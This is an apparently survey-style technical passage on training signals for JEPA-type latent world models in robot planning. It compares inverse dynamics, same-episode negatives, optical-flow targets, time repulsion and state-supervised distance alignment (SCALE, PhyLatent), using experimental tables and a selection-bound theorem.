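A robot recording contains the order of the frames and, usually, the action taken between each frame and the next. SIGReg and similar regularizers use neither, so they cannot rule out an encoder that represents only the background. A loss that depends on how embeddings change within an episode can rule it out without the bounding boxes that Zhu and colleagues supplied.

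### Recovering the action from two embeddings

In inverse dynamics, as in PLDM, a small network h recovers the action from the embeddings before and after it. The loss is

L = (1/m) E‖h(zₜ, zₜ₊₁) − aₜ‖²,

where aₜ is the recorded action and m is its number of coordinates. The training signal also reaches the encoder. If a gripper moved two centimetres to the left, the two embeddings have to differ in a way that lets h calculate this.

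*H-JEPA* proves that an encoder that captures only the background cannot make this loss small. With such an encoder, h receives the same pair of embeddings at every step of an episode, so its best output is the average action for that scene. The remaining error is the variance of the actions around that average. If each action coordinate has variance 1 and the scene gives no information about the action, the loss cannot fall below 1. If the average action is instead +0.6 in half the scenes and −0.6 in the others, the scene explains 0.36 of the variance and the minimum is 0.64.

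At an inverse-dynamics weight of 50, a minimum of 1 adds 50 to the total loss, compared with about 0.0013 from pooling time steps in SIGReg in the earlier example. The minimum also doesn't depend on the batch size.

This result covers only exact slow-feature collapse. If a coordinate contains the arm's position multiplied by 0.01, the arm hardly affects latent distance, but h can still recover the action by multiplying that value by 100.

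Distant goals can also share an embedding when the loss is zero. Suppose a dot moves along a line of length 1 by at most 0.1 per step, and an encoder maps its position x to cos(8πx) and sin(8πx), which wraps the line around a circle four times. The largest step turns the embedding by 144 degrees, less than half a turn, so h can recover every action. A predictor can compute the next embedding by rotating the current one by the same angle. Both losses are zero, yet the positions 0.10, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.85 all have the same embedding.

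Training doesn't seem to favour such solutions, at least in simple cases. In *Sensorimotor World Models*, Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) trained an encoder on images of a dot that the actions moved around a plane, using only the prediction and inverse-dynamics losses. Nearly all the variance in the embeddings lay in two of the 64 directions, and the encoder mapped a grid of dot positions to a nearly square grid of embeddings.

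The form of h matters too. *Delta-JEPA* (2026) gives the network only the difference zₜ₊₁ − zₜ, which cancels anything that is the same in both embeddings. On four control tasks, this consistently worked better than giving the network the two embeddings side by side.

### Sixteen models on DROID

*H-JEPA* tested how inverse dynamics and SIGReg combine by training 16 models on DROID. They covered every combination of two SIGReg weights (0 and 0.08), four inverse-dynamics weights (0, 50, 100 and 200), and a stop-gradient on the prediction target, either present or absent. All the models also had the prediction loss:

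| Additional losses | Models | Effective rank, out of 384 | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No SIGReg, with or without inverse dynamics | 8 | 1 to 14 | Worse than not moving |
| SIGReg alone | 2 | High | Close to not moving |
| SIGReg and inverse dynamics | 6 | High | Much better than not moving, best at weight 100 |

SIGReg therefore restored the rank, and inverse dynamics made the embedding useful for planning. The stop-gradient didn't change the outcome.

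Each of the 16 cells had only one training seed, and the error bars cover only variation in the planner. The broad pattern is convincing because it holds across several cells, but it is much less certain that a weight of 100 is better than 50 or 200. In a separate experiment with three training seeds per setting, the SIGReg and inverse-dynamics weights had to increase together. A large inverse-dynamics weight with a small SIGReg weight barely beat an arm that stayed still, and a large SIGReg weight with a small inverse-dynamics weight did worse than staying still.

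The low ranks without SIGReg are surprising, since a constant embedding gives a high inverse dynamics loss. But a high loss doesn't ensure that gradient descent finds a better solution. Low rank also doesn't fully explain the poor planning, because DROID's actions have seven coordinates, which an embedding with an effective rank of 14 could in principle represent.

### When inverse dynamics is the only protection

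Inverse dynamics alone works on simpler tasks. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang et al., 2026) reports success rates of 94% on TwoRoom, 63% on Reacher, 83% on Push-T and 85% on OGBench-Cube. The rates it cites for LeWM are 87%, 86%, 96% and 74%.

Liu and colleagues also examined how embeddings change along individual OGBench-Cube trajectories. For LeWM, an average of 17 directions accounted for 95% of the squared change between consecutive embeddings, compared with 30.2 for the model with inverse dynamics. SIGReg's test on pooled embeddings doesn't control how these changes are spread across directions.

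Moving distractors expose a weakness. Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026), in *CF-JEPA*, added two coloured rectangles that slide along the edge of the image at constant speed, without covering the task. They compared LeWM and an inverse-dynamics model with CF-JEPA, which divides its 192 coordinates into two groups:

- The first 128 coordinates are for what the agent controls. Their predictor receives the action, and inverse dynamics applies only to them.
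- The other 64 are for everything else. Their predictor doesn't receive the action, and an adversarial loss penalizes the encoder if a network can recover the action from them.

SIGReg applies to the whole embedding, but the planner measures distance only in the first 128 coordinates. With the two rectangles present, the success rates in percent were:

| Task | LeWM | Inverse dynamics without SIGReg | CF-JEPA |
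|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 7 | 10 | 48 |
| Push-T | 1 | 86 | 87 |
| OGBench-Cube | 42 | 84 | 85 |
| TwoRoom | 33 | 98 | 95 |

On Reacher with the rectangles, the inverse-dynamics model collapsed to a single direction by the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², another estimate of how many directions share the variance. Without the rectangles, its ratio was 3.71. Byrd and colleagues suggest that Reacher's thin arm covers too few pixels to give the encoder much to learn from. On Push-T with 64 rectangles, the inverse-dynamics model's success fell to 27% and CF-JEPA's to 57%. The inverse-dynamics results also varied widely between seeds because some runs collapsed completely.

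The division can put useful information in the second group of coordinates, where it cannot affect the planner's cost even if it defines the goal. CF-JEPA succeeded on Push-T less often without distractor rectangles (78% of the time) than with them. Byrd and colleagues suspect that SIGReg forces the second group to vary, and that this group encodes information about the block when there are no distractors to represent. Consistent with this, probes recovered the block's position and angle from the first group more accurately when the training images contained rectangles.

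### Objects the agent is not moving

Inverse dynamics provides no direct reason to represent an object that doesn't help to identify the action. The three-dot experiment in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* shows the cost. The figures are again root-mean-square errors per coordinate:

| Model | Controlled dot | Stationary dot | Randomly moving dot |
|---|---|---|---|
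| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.272 | 0.298 |
| Image reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.182 |
| Untrained network | 0.235 | 0.265 | 0.278 |

Inverse dynamics recovered the controlled dot, which the model with VICReg's terms had missed, but its error on the stationary dot was slightly higher than the untrained network's. Sobal and colleagues therefore warn that inverse dynamics may be unsuitable for training a general encoder before anyone knows the task.

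Many planning tests would not reveal this loss. If the start and goal images come from the same episode and a plate never moves, it is in the same place in both images, so encoding it wouldn't help the planner. The loss matters if the goal image shows the plate somewhere else, or if the goal depends on something that moves independently, as when a robot has to hand a cup to a person. An encoder that omits the person gives the same embedding whether or not the person is within reach of the cup.

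The available actions can determine which properties of a single object the encoder keeps. Ivashkov and colleagues used a triangle that could move and turn. When the actions could not turn it and its angle changed at random, a decoder trained on the embeddings drew a blob averaged over all orientations. The decoder drew a sharp triangle when the actions controlled both position and angle. An agent whose encoder was trained on the first kind of data would therefore be unable to recognize a goal angle, even if it later became able to turn the triangle.

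A block that the agent moves by contact is a less clear case. When the pusher in Push-T moves, its own change of position largely reveals the action, whether or not it touches the block. Ivashkov and colleagues measured how much of the variance in each quantity a probe could explain, where 1 is perfect:

| Push-T quantity | Inverse dynamics, linear probe | SIGReg, linear probe | Inverse dynamics, nonlinear probe | SIGReg, nonlinear probe |
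|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher position | 0.993 | 0.954 | 0.988 | 0.986 |
| Block position | 0.946 | 0.973 | 0.981 | 0.996 |
| Block angle | 0.664 | 0.931 | 0.882 | 0.987 |

The inverse-dynamics model kept information about the block, but the nonlinear probe left 11.8% of the variance in the block's angle unexplained, compared with 1.3% for SIGReg. On OGBench-Cube, the inverse-dynamics model represented the cube's position slightly better than SIGReg did, so objects that move only by contact aren't always represented worse.

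Combining an inverse dynamics loss with variance and covariance terms may reduce the problem. The three-dot model trained with inverse dynamics had neither term, so nothing encouraged it to use the remaining directions. In *H-JEPA*'s DROID model, which used both losses, the scene still accounted for most of the variance, though this doesn't establish that the model kept the position of any particular object.

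Inverse dynamics also depends on actions having visible, distinguishable effects. If an arm is pressed against a wall, pushing gently and pushing hard may produce identical images. Ivashkov and colleagues also mention the opposite risk, that something the agent doesn't control may happen to change along with its actions in the recordings. If a human operator's hand appears in the image and always moves with the robot, the encoder can use the hand to recover the action.

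### Negatives from the same episode

Contrastive learning can remove the advantage of encoding the background without training the model to recover actions. The negatives usually come from other episodes, so an encoder can identify the right frame by its background. Gulati and Nemenman instead took negatives from other moments of the same trajectory.

An encoder that represents only the background then gives the positive and all the negatives the same embedding, so its InfoNCE loss is as high as a constant encoder's. To reduce the loss, the encoder has to represent something that changes during the trajectory.

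This change was enough to recover the dot's position and the pendulum's angle when the noise was fixed. The errors stayed close to those of networks trained directly on the true positions and angles, even as the noise became stronger. The pendulum embeddings again formed a ring ordered by angle, whereas negatives from other recordings had produced separate clusters. These tests measured what a probe could recover and did not involve planning.

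The method has trouble when the background drifts over about the length of the recording, as when a shadow crosses the table during a clip. The shadow's position can identify the right moment, so the encoder benefits from representing it. In the dot experiment, which used 17 frames per trajectory, the error was highest when the noise persisted for roughly that long. Longer trajectories reduced this peak but did not remove it.

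Each trajectory also has to cover enough different states. If an arm barely moves during a clip, comparing its frames reveals little about the rest of its range. But if a trajectory repeats states, as when a pendulum returns to the same angle and velocity, the loss treats the identical states as a positive and a negative and pushes their embeddings apart. Gulati and Nemenman suggest limiting periodic trajectories to one period. They tested only InfoNCE losses, and whether a similar change would help non-contrastive learners is an open question.

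### Softer targets from optical flow

Treating every other frame as equally wrong is a problem in manipulation too, because an arm may pass through nearly the same position several times. Chen and colleagues address this with optical flow, an estimate of how far and in which direction each part of an image has moved. Their loss compares changes from the current frame as follows:

1. Take the true next frame and six other frames from the same episode as candidates.
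2. Subtract the current embedding from the predicted next embedding to obtain the predicted change. Do the same with each candidate's embedding.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the predicted change and each candidate's change, and convert the similarities into probabilities p.
4. Compute the optical flow from the current image to each candidate, and measure its distance d from the flow to the true next frame. Pixels that move more count for more, so a large still background doesn't hide a small moving gripper.
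5. Set the target probabilities q in proportion to exp(−d/20), and train the model to make p match q by minimizing −Σ q log p.

Suppose three candidates have flow distances of 0, 5 and 60 pixels. Ordinary InfoNCE gives them targets of 1, 0 and 0. The softer targets are about 0.55, 0.43 and 0.03, so the model no longer has to separate two nearly identical movements.

Chen and colleagues added this loss to LeWM and compared planning success, in percent:

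| Task | LeWM | With optical-flow loss | Inverse dynamics without SIGReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| OGBench-Cube, random backgrounds | 52 | 78 | 78 |
| LIBERO-Object | 14 | 54 | 40 |
| OGBench-Cube | 74 | 76 | 84 |
| Push-T | 90 | 90 | 83 |
| TwoRoom | 86 | 88 | 99 |
| Reacher | 80 | 78 | 66 |

The loss greatly improved LeWM on the two tasks with varied scenes and made little difference on the other four. Each figure comes from 50 episodes, so the gains of 13 and 20 episodes are unlikely to be due to chance, but the seven-episode lead over inverse dynamics on LIBERO-Object could be.

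Drawing negatives from the same episode explains only part of the improvement:

| Losses besides prediction | OGBench-Cube, random backgrounds | LIBERO-Object |
|---|---|---|
| SIGReg | 52 | 14 |
| SIGReg and ordinary same-episode InfoNCE | 56 | 34 |
| Optical-flow loss | 58 | 14 |
| SIGReg and optical-flow loss | 78 | 54 |

On the cube task, ordinary InfoNCE succeeded in only two more episodes than LeWM, so the softer targets evidently matter. SIGReg also matters, because the optical-flow loss gave no improvement on LIBERO-Object without it.

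The new loss didn't fully remove the backgrounds' effect. With random backgrounds, it reduced the probe's error in the cube's position from 10.49 to 5.10 centimetres, but the error was only 0.62 centimetres with the original background. The 78% success rate can also overstate what the encoder captures. Byrd and colleagues found that success on OGBench-Cube didn't change when they moved the camera so that the robot was out of view. Because the actions specify the gripper's movement directly, the planner needs a meaningful goal embedding but little visual information about the robot's current state.

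Neither OGBench-Cube nor LIBERO-Object requires the right orientation, so the large gains there don't show that the loss recovers angles. Push-T does require the block's angle to be within 20 degrees of the target, and success there stayed at 90%.

The method assumes a still background. If a person walks behind the robot, optical flow registers the person's movement too, and the targets may depend more on the person than on the gripper.

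### Rewarding change over time

A simpler way to discourage constant embeddings is to reward them for changing. *H-JEPA* calls this time repulsion and adds the term

w · average of ‖zₜ₊₁ − zₜ‖²,

with a negative weight w. PLDM's smoothness term has the same form but a positive weight. Time repulsion needs no action labels, although the world model in these experiments still used actions for prediction.

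The difficulty is that the term rewards any movement. For a coordinate with variance 1, let ϱ be its average squared change between frames and e the smallest possible error in predicting its next value. Encoding it adds e to the prediction loss and subtracts |w|ϱ through the repulsion term. With θ = e/ϱ, the unpredictable share of its movement, the total is

e − |w|ϱ = ϱ(θ − |w|).

The background has zero loss because e and ϱ are both zero. A moving coordinate therefore has a lower loss than the background exactly when θ is less than |w|. θ is 0 for an arm that follows its commands exactly, 0.5 for a screen that changes at random every frame, and 1 for an object on a random walk. With a weight of −0.3, the arm would have a lower loss than the background, while the screen and the object on a random walk would have a higher one.

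Real robot arms are harder to predict. In the DROID model trained with inverse dynamics, θ was about 0.51 for the encoded features as a whole. If that figure holds for the arm, almost no value of the weight can favour the arm without also favouring random distractors.

*H-JEPA* tried three repulsion weights on DROID, with three training seeds each. The last column gives the relative change in the model's predictions when it received the actions from another episode:

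| Training | Final planning score (%) | χ | Sensitivity to actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repulsion or inverse dynamics | −81.03 | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| Repulsion, w = −0.05 | 2.44 | 0.17 | 0.301 |
| Repulsion, w = −0.5 | −15.18 | 0.84 | 0.210 |
| Repulsion, w = −5 | −5.96 | 0.92 | 0.529 |
| Inverse dynamics, no repulsion | 30.66 | 0.12 | 0.280 |

Repulsion prevented slow-feature collapse at every weight, and the predictions still depended on the actions. But planning was never clearly better than leaving the arm motionless, because the best score, 2.44%, had a standard error of 5.80. At the two larger weights, most of the variance lay within episodes and planning was worse.

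The model with the smallest repulsion weight resembles the inverse-dynamics model in both χ and sensitivity to actions, but its planning score is far lower. An embedding can therefore change within an episode and respond to actions without providing a useful distance to the goal.

### Matching the signal to the goal

The choice between these signals depends on what defines the goal and what the recordings contain:

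| Signal | Content it favours | Content it may miss | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse dynamics | Whatever reveals the action, especially the agent's own body | Stationary objects and those that move independently | Action labels, and actions with distinguishable visible effects |
| Same-episode negatives | Whatever distinguishes moments in an episode | Objects that stay still throughout | Varied episodes, with few repeated states and no slow drift |
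| Same-episode candidates with optical flow | Visible motion that the model can predict | Objects that stay still throughout | A still background, a flow estimator and, in the tests so far, SIGReg |
| Time repulsion | Anything that changes between frames | Stationary objects, and the distinction between the agent and other moving things | A suitable weight, which may not exist |

None of these signals directly trains the encoder to represent an object that stays still in every recording. If a robot will later need to open a drawer, the safest remedy is to include episodes in which the drawer moves. An encoder trained with inverse dynamics may still leave out the drawer if the arm alone is enough to infer the action, whereas a comparison within the episode can also use the drawer's movement.

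## Goal information that barely affects distance

A planner may ignore the drawer even if the recordings show it moving and the encoder learns its position. A variable that changes the embedding only slightly has little influence on which plan the planner chooses. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) distinguishes information sufficiency, which means that a decoder can recover the quantities that matter to the task from the embedding, from decision-metric alignment, which means that latent distance ranks plans in the same order as their real outcomes.

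In the two-ball experiment, even a nonlinear probe couldn't locate the red ball from the embedding, so the embedding didn't contain enough information. An embedding that has the information but the wrong distances needs a different remedy, because the encoder may already have learned everything the planner needs.

### An exact decoder and an uninformative distance

Hu and colleagues prove that information sufficiency doesn't imply alignment by constructing an embedding from which a linear decoder recovers the state exactly, while latent distance is almost uncorrelated with distance between states. The smallest version has two coordinates. Let θ be a block's angle and b the brightness of a lamp, both Gaussian with variance 1 and independent, and let the embedding be z = (b, 0.1θ). A decoder recovers the angle by multiplying the last coordinate by 10. For two independent scenes, the squared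 latent distance is

‖z − z′‖² = (b − b′)² + 0.01(θ − θ′)².

Each difference is Gaussian with variance 2, so its square has variance 8. The lamp's term is independent of the angle, so the covariance between ‖z − z′‖² and (θ − θ′)² is 0.01 × 8 = 0.08. The correlation is therefore

0.08 / √(8.0008 × 8) ≈ 0.01.

In the general version, k of the d coordinates hold the task's state variables multiplied by α, and the others have variance 1 and are independent of the task. The correlation is then

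ρ = [1 + (d − k)/(kα⁴)]^(−1/2).

It approaches zero as α does, although the decoder stays exact for every α above zero.

The formula also shows why equal variances may not be enough. At α = 1, every direction has variance 1, as SIGReg requires. With three state variables and 192 coordinates, ρ is then 1/√64, or 0.125, because the other 189 directions account for more than 98% of the average squared distance. Equalizing the variances restored the block's angle in the earlier example only because that embedding had three coordinates and the task used all of them.

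### Correlations in trained models

Hu and colleagues measured both properties on five tasks. They drew 1.12 million pairs of held-out frames per task and computed the rank correlation between squared latent distance and squared distance in task state. The task state consists of standardized variables chosen for each task, such as the positions of the pusher and block and the block's angle in Push-T. They also trained linear decoders on the embeddings. The last two columns give the average share of variance that these decoders explained:

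| Task | Distance correlation, LeWM | Distance correlation, DINO-WM | Decoded, LeWM | Decoded, DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | .13 | .70 | .923 | .867 |
| Reacher | .18 | .46 | .999 | .990 |
| OGBench-Cube | .00 | .46 | .811 | .845 |
| TwoRoom | .41 | .85 | .995 | .997 |
| PointMaze | .52 | .50 | .999 | .998 |

On Push-T, the state is easier to decode from LeWM's embedding than from DINO-WM's, yet LeWM's distances reflect it far less. The same gap between decoding and distance appears on Reacher, where decoding is almost perfect but the correlation is only .18.

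The zero on OGBench-Cube is a less clear example because part of the information was missing from LeWM. One of the nine task variables describes the gripper's orientation in a form that neither a linear nor a small nonlinear probe could recover. But the cube's position was easy to decode, at about .99 for each coordinate.

Planning was not always better when the correlation was higher. With iCEM, a more sample-efficient version of the cross-entropy method, DINO-WM succeeded in 51.7% of Push-T attempts and LeWM in 63.9%, averaged over five search budgets. DINO-WM also did worse on Reacher. The reason seems to be its predictor, whose errors relative to the spread of outcomes were about eight times LeWM's on Push-T and three times LeWM's on Reacher. On PointMaze, the two correlations are nearly equal, but DINO-WM's success rate was 9.5 percentage points higher.

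These correlations also come from random pairs of frames, but a planner ranks outcomes that share a start and a goal, so differences between scenes don't affect its ranking. *CARE-WM* (2026) therefore computes a correlation for each start-goal pair, then averages them. To test the predictor, it compares predicted latent costs with the latent costs of the real outcomes. To test the encoder, it compares the latent costs of the real outcomes with the physical task cost.

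### Two plans for one cube

*PhyLatent* applies this separation to individual decisions. In one replay, a robot arm running LeWM had failed to bring a cube to its goal on OGBench-Cube. The researchers returned the simulator to the state in which the planner had made its choice and took another action sequence from the same search, one that the planner had scored in its tenth round. They then ran both sequences from that state:

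| | Original plan | Alternative plan |
|---|---|---|
| Cube's final distance from the goal | 10.00 cm | 1.49 cm |
| Distance from the goal in the full physical state | 2.026 | 0.473 |
| Latent cost of the real outcome | 207.37 | 345.24 |

The task allows an error of 4 centimetres, so the alternative succeeds and the original fails. The alternative is also closer to the goal when the arm and gripper are included, but its latent cost is about two thirds higher than the original's.

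The researchers computed the costs in the last row from encoded images of the actual outcomes, without using the predictor. Even perfect predictions of both outcomes would have given the same costs and ranked the failed plan first, so improving the predictor could not have corrected this error.

In another replay from the same paper, the predictor was at fault. The real outcome of the failed plan had a latent cost of 227.16 and that of the successful plan had a cost of 81.32, so the encoder ranked them correctly. Before execution, however, the predicted costs were 2.87 for the failed plan and 55.00 for the successful one, because the predictor was wrong about where the plans would end.

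These replays show where the error lies, but we can't tell from the costs of 207.37 and 345.24 whether the encoder had lost the cube's position in those scenes or gave it too little weight. The high decoding scores for cube position in Hu and colleagues' LeWM models make the second explanation more likely, but those scores are averages over many scenes and come from different training runs.

Correct costs also might not have made the robot succeed. The cross-entropy method doesn't simply execute its lowest-cost candidate, so a single good candidate might not have changed the final plan. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate the errors and drew them from failed attempts, so the cases don't show how common the errors are.

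### How often the order is wrong

To measure the encoder's errors more broadly, *PhyLatent* uses an ordering-violation rate:

1. Choose a frame x and rank other frames by how far their physical states are from that of x.
2. Draw a near frame n from the closest quarter and a far frame f from the most distant quarter.
3. Scale all the embeddings to length 1 and compute the latent distances from x to n and to f.
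4. Count a violation if the far frame is no farther away than the near one in latent distance.

The rate is the percentage of comparisons that are violations, so random distances would give about 50%. LeWM's rate was 45.51% on OGBench-Cube, 47.68% on TwoRoom, 47.60% on Reacher and 38.38% on Push-T. Each figure comes from 192,000 comparisons.

Three of these rates are close to chance, yet LeWM's planner succeeded in 69.67% of attempts on OGBench-Cube, 83.17% on TwoRoom and 82.33% on Reacher. Differences between episodes probably explain much of the discrepancy, because they affect the rate but not the planner's ranking within one scene. The rate is therefore better for comparing encoders than for predicting how often a planner will fail. It also uses embeddings scaled to length 1, whereas the planner uses their original lengths.

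### Training distances to match the state

Hu and colleagues' remedy, SCALE, trains the encoder so that latent distance follows distance in task state. It keeps LeWM's prediction loss and SIGReg and adds a third term. At each training step, SCALE draws 4,096 pairs of frames, half from within the same short clip and half from different episodes. For pair k, with embeddings z and z′ and task states q and q′, it computes

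xₖ = ‖z − z′‖² and yₖ = ‖q − q′‖².

The added loss is

L = 1 − corr(x, y),

where corr is the ordinary correlation over all the pairs. The loss is zero when squared latent distance rises in exact proportion to squared state distance, apart from a constant. Multiplying every embedding by 10 leaves it unchanged, so SIGReg still sets the overall scale.

In the example with z = (b, 0.1θ), the encoder can lower this loss by enlarging the angle's coordinate or shrinking the lamp's. A loss that only measured whether a decoder could recover the angle would already be zero.

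The simulator supplies the task state during training. Afterwards the planner works from images alone and its search is no slower.

### What the correlation guarantees

A theorem by Hu and colleagues shows how errors in distance and errors in prediction combine. Fix a start, a goal and M candidate plans. For each plan, let Q be the squared distance between its real final state and the goal state. The theorem limits how much worse the plan with the lowest predicted latent cost can be than the best candidate:

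Q(chosen) − Q(best) ≤ 2s_q √(M(1 − ρ)) + (2s_q/s_z)(2CD + D²).

Here s_q is the standard deviation of Q over the candidates, s_z is the standard deviation of the latent costs of their real outcomes, and ρ is the correlation between Q and those costs. C is the largest latent distance from a real outcome to the goal, and D is the largest prediction error.

The proof follows the choice in two steps:

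1. A prediction error of at most D changes a squared distance of at most C² by no more than 2CD + D². The chosen plan has the lowest predicted cost, so the latent cost of its real outcome exceeds that of the best candidate by at most twice this amount.
2. Standardize the list of latent costs and the list of Q values. The squared length of the difference between the two standardized lists is 2M(1 − ρ). The gap between any two of its entries is therefore at most 2√(M(1 − ρ)), which limits how far the two rankings can disagree.

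When ρ = 1 and D = 0, the planner picks the best candidate. This guarantee weakens quickly as the correlation ρ falls below 1. With 300 candidates and perfect prediction (D = 0), ρ = .9 allows an excess of up to 11 standard deviations of Q. Keeping the excess within one standard deviation would require ρ above .999.

The theorem gives no useful bound when the correlation ρ is below .5. At ρ = .5 the bound is already √600, or about 24.5, standard deviations, and any two of 300 values lie within that distance of each other. The bound is a worst-case limit, so real planners can do much better. The theorem is valuable because it shows that a better predictor reduces only the term with D, while better distances reduce only the term with ρ.

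### SCALE against better decoding

SCALE might help only because training on the state gives the encoder more information about it. Hu and colleagues tested this with a control that uses the same state variables but has no loss on distances. Instead, a small network learns to predict the state from the embedding during training. This network can multiply a weak coordinate by a large number, so accurate prediction doesn't require the encoder to strengthen it.

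The next table compares distance correlation and planning success. Success is an average over iCEM searches that score between 30 and 9,000 candidates, with two training runs per model and 600 episodes per run at each search size:

| Task | Correlation: LeWM | Control | SCALE | Success (%): LeWM | Control | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | .13 | .18 | .77 | 63.9 | 69.1 | 68.3 |
| Reacher | .18 | .17 | .53 | 78.8 | 80.0 | 81.4 |
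| OGBench-Cube | .00 | .03 | .56 | 64.3 | 68.4 | 70.8 |
| TwoRoom | .41 | .41 | .77 | 82.5 | 83.3 | 92.7 |
| PointMaze | .52 | .52 | .80 | 80.9 | 78.7 | 83.4 |

SCALE's gains over LeWM are 4.4, 2.6, 6.5, 10.2 and 2.5 points. With the ordinary cross-entropy method, they are 2.4, 0.3, 3.2, 11.7 and 1.4 points.

As Hu and colleagues intended, the control raised the share of variance that a linear decoder explained on Push-T from .923 to .984, above SCALE's .947, while hardly changing the distance correlation.

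TwoRoom gives the clearest evidence that distance matters separately from decodability. The agent's position could already be decoded almost perfectly from LeWM. Improving decoding added less than a point, while SCALE added ten. Some of SCALE's gain may come from better prediction, because it also reduced the relative prediction error by a fifth.

On Push-T, however, the control slightly outperformed SCALE despite its much lower correlation. On OGBench-Cube, the control achieved 4.1 of SCALE's 6.5 points, possibly because it supplied the gripper orientation that LeWM had lost. Making the state easier to decode can therefore also improve planning, particularly if the encoder represented it poorly.

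Stronger alignment can also reduce success. In a single training run on PointMaze, a weight of 0.03 on the correlation loss gave 91.7% success, the standard weight of 0.1 gave 83.4%, and a weight of 1 gave 75.2%, below the 80.2% without the loss. This may be because task state in PointMaze is a position, and straight-line distance between positions ignores walls. A strong correlation loss would then train the encoder to place points on either side of a wall close together, even if the route between them is long.

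### PhyLatent and its rivals

PhyLatent also trains a small network to predict physical state from both encoded and predicted embeddings. It adds four further losses to LeWM, which keep embeddings stable when brightness or colour changes, make predicted and encoded futures agree, separate the predictions for different actions, and train a network to recognize noise added to future embeddings.

The average success rate over four tasks rose from 79.92% for LeWM to 86.54%. The researchers also tested LeWM with state prediction alone, an inverse-dynamics model of the kind Ivashkov and colleagues introduced, and Sub-JEPA, which applies a Gaussian regularizer within random subspaces of the embedding:

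| Task | LeWM | State prediction only | PhyLatent | Inverse dynamics | Sub-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGBench-Cube | 69.67 | 80.67 | 81.67 | 83.67 | 76.83 |
| TwoRoom | 83.17 | 96.33 | 96.83 | 100.00 | 94.17 |
| Reacher | 82.33 | 67.17 | 82.17 | 73.17 | 84.83 |
| Push-T | 84.50 | 82.83 | 85.50 | 85.83 | 89.50 |
| Average | 79.92 | 81.75 | 86.54 | 85.67 | 86.33 |

PhyLatent has the highest average but is not the best on any task. Inverse dynamics did better on OGBench-Cube and TwoRoom, and Sub-JEPA did better on Reacher and Push-T. Neither method uses physical state. PhyLatent's average is 0.21 points higher than Sub-JEPA's, which is far too small to establish a difference with 600 episodes per task. Each method had only one trained model per task, so the results don't show how much success varies between training runs.

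State prediction alone produced most of the gain on OGBench-Cube and TwoRoom but lowered performance on Reacher by 15 points. The other losses prevented that drop, but the comparison doesn't show which of them was responsible.

The ordering-violation rate fell in all four environments, to 32.82% on OGBench-Cube, 26.67% on TwoRoom, 33.46% on Reacher and 30.71% on Push-T. Planning success did not always improve, and on Reacher it stayed the same. When the researchers removed the loss that makes predicted and encoded futures agree, violations on OGBench-Cube fell further, to 28.85%, but success dropped from 81.67% to 79.33%.

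### State supervision with other planners

How the planner uses the embedding determines whether better decoding helps. *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents PSG-JEPA, which adds two training tasks to LeWM. In one, a small network predicts the robot's own state, such as its joint angles and gripper position, from each embedding. In the other, another small network predicts how much the joint angles changed between two embeddings up to three model steps apart.

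On OGBench-Cube, decoders could hardly recover the gripper's orientation from LeWM, with a correlation of at most .11 between estimated and true values. With PSG-JEPA, the correlation reached .98. After five passes through the planner's training data, planning succeeded 95.0% of the time with PSG-JEPA, compared with 80.7% for LeWM. On a real two-armed robot, policies that started from PSG-JEPA's encoder succeeded in 79.3% of attempts at three tasks, compared with 60.0% for LeWM.

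The planner is a trained network that takes the current and goal embeddings and outputs an action, and none of these results involves latent distance. Like a decoder, the network can amplify a weak coordinate and use information that would barely affect a Euclidean cost. PSG-JEPA therefore shows that state supervision helps a learned planner, but leaves open whether it would help one that minimizes distance.

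Even with a learned planner, being able to decode the robot's state did not guarantee successful planning. When Yan and colleagues removed the joint-angle changes and kept the state prediction, decoders still recovered the state well, with an average correlation of .93, but planning success fell to 81.3%. When they removed the state prediction instead, the correlation dropped to .69 and planning success stayed at 93.3%.

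Liu and colleagues used latent distance for planning. They trained the embeddings with state prediction as well as inverse dynamics. The state-prediction network reads two consecutive embeddings so that it can also recover velocities. Compared with inverse dynamics alone, success rose by 22 points on Reacher, 15 on Push-T, 6 on TwoRoom and 2 on OGBench-Cube. Their model has no loss on distances, so making the state easier to decode evidently also made Euclidean distance more useful for planning in these tasks. Inverse dynamics can represent objects and thin limbs poorly, and state prediction may have helped mainly by adding that missing information.

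How well a probe recovers actions from an encoder may not indicate how well the encoder supports planning. In *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026), probes recovered actions about equally well from two encoders trained with different forms of inverse dynamics, but the encoders differed in planning success on Push-T.

### Putting the goal back by hand

Latent distance was originally attractive because nobody had to measure where the block was. SCALE and PhyLatent need that measurement for their training data. A critic can fairly object that they manually reintroduce the knowledge of the goal that self-supervised learning was supposed to make unnecessary. Someone who can measure the block's position and angle in every frame could also train a network to estimate them from images and write an ordinary reward from those estimates.

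Hu and colleagues answer part of this objection by showing that SCALE doesn't depend on a careful choice of variables. They repeated four tasks with the simulator's full state, including velocities and redundant coordinates, which gave OGBench-Cube 22 variables instead of nine. Average success changed by no more than 1.2 points in seven of eight comparisons and rose by 2.6 in the eighth. The designer may not have to know which variables define the goal, but still needs a simulator or sensors that record them.

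The choice of variables also sets their relative importance. SCALE gives every standardized variable the same weight, so an angle recorded as both a sine and a cosine counts twice. *SWIM* (2026), a follow-up, learns the weights from recorded behaviour and adds a term to the selection bound for the mismatch between the learned weights and those the task requires. The designer no longer has to choose the weights, but the method still starts from recorded state.

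Goals that nobody anticipated are a harder problem. Suppose an embedding has two independent coordinates with equal variance, the position of a puck and the direction of a mark painted on it. If the supervised state contains only the position, squared distances in the embedding and in the state have a correlation of 1/√2, or about .71. The encoder can raise it to 1 by shrinking the mark's coordinate to zero. SIGReg counteracts this, but the correlation loss still penalizes any variable that the designer left out. A later goal that depends on the mark could be harder to reach than with plain LeWM. The SCALE experiments don't test this, since their supervised variables describe every goal.

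Some variables are also harder to label than others. A robot records its own joint angles anyway, so the labels for PSG-JEPA take almost no extra work to collect. Obtaining an object's pose requires a simulator, a tracking system or human labelling, and most manipulation goals concern objects.

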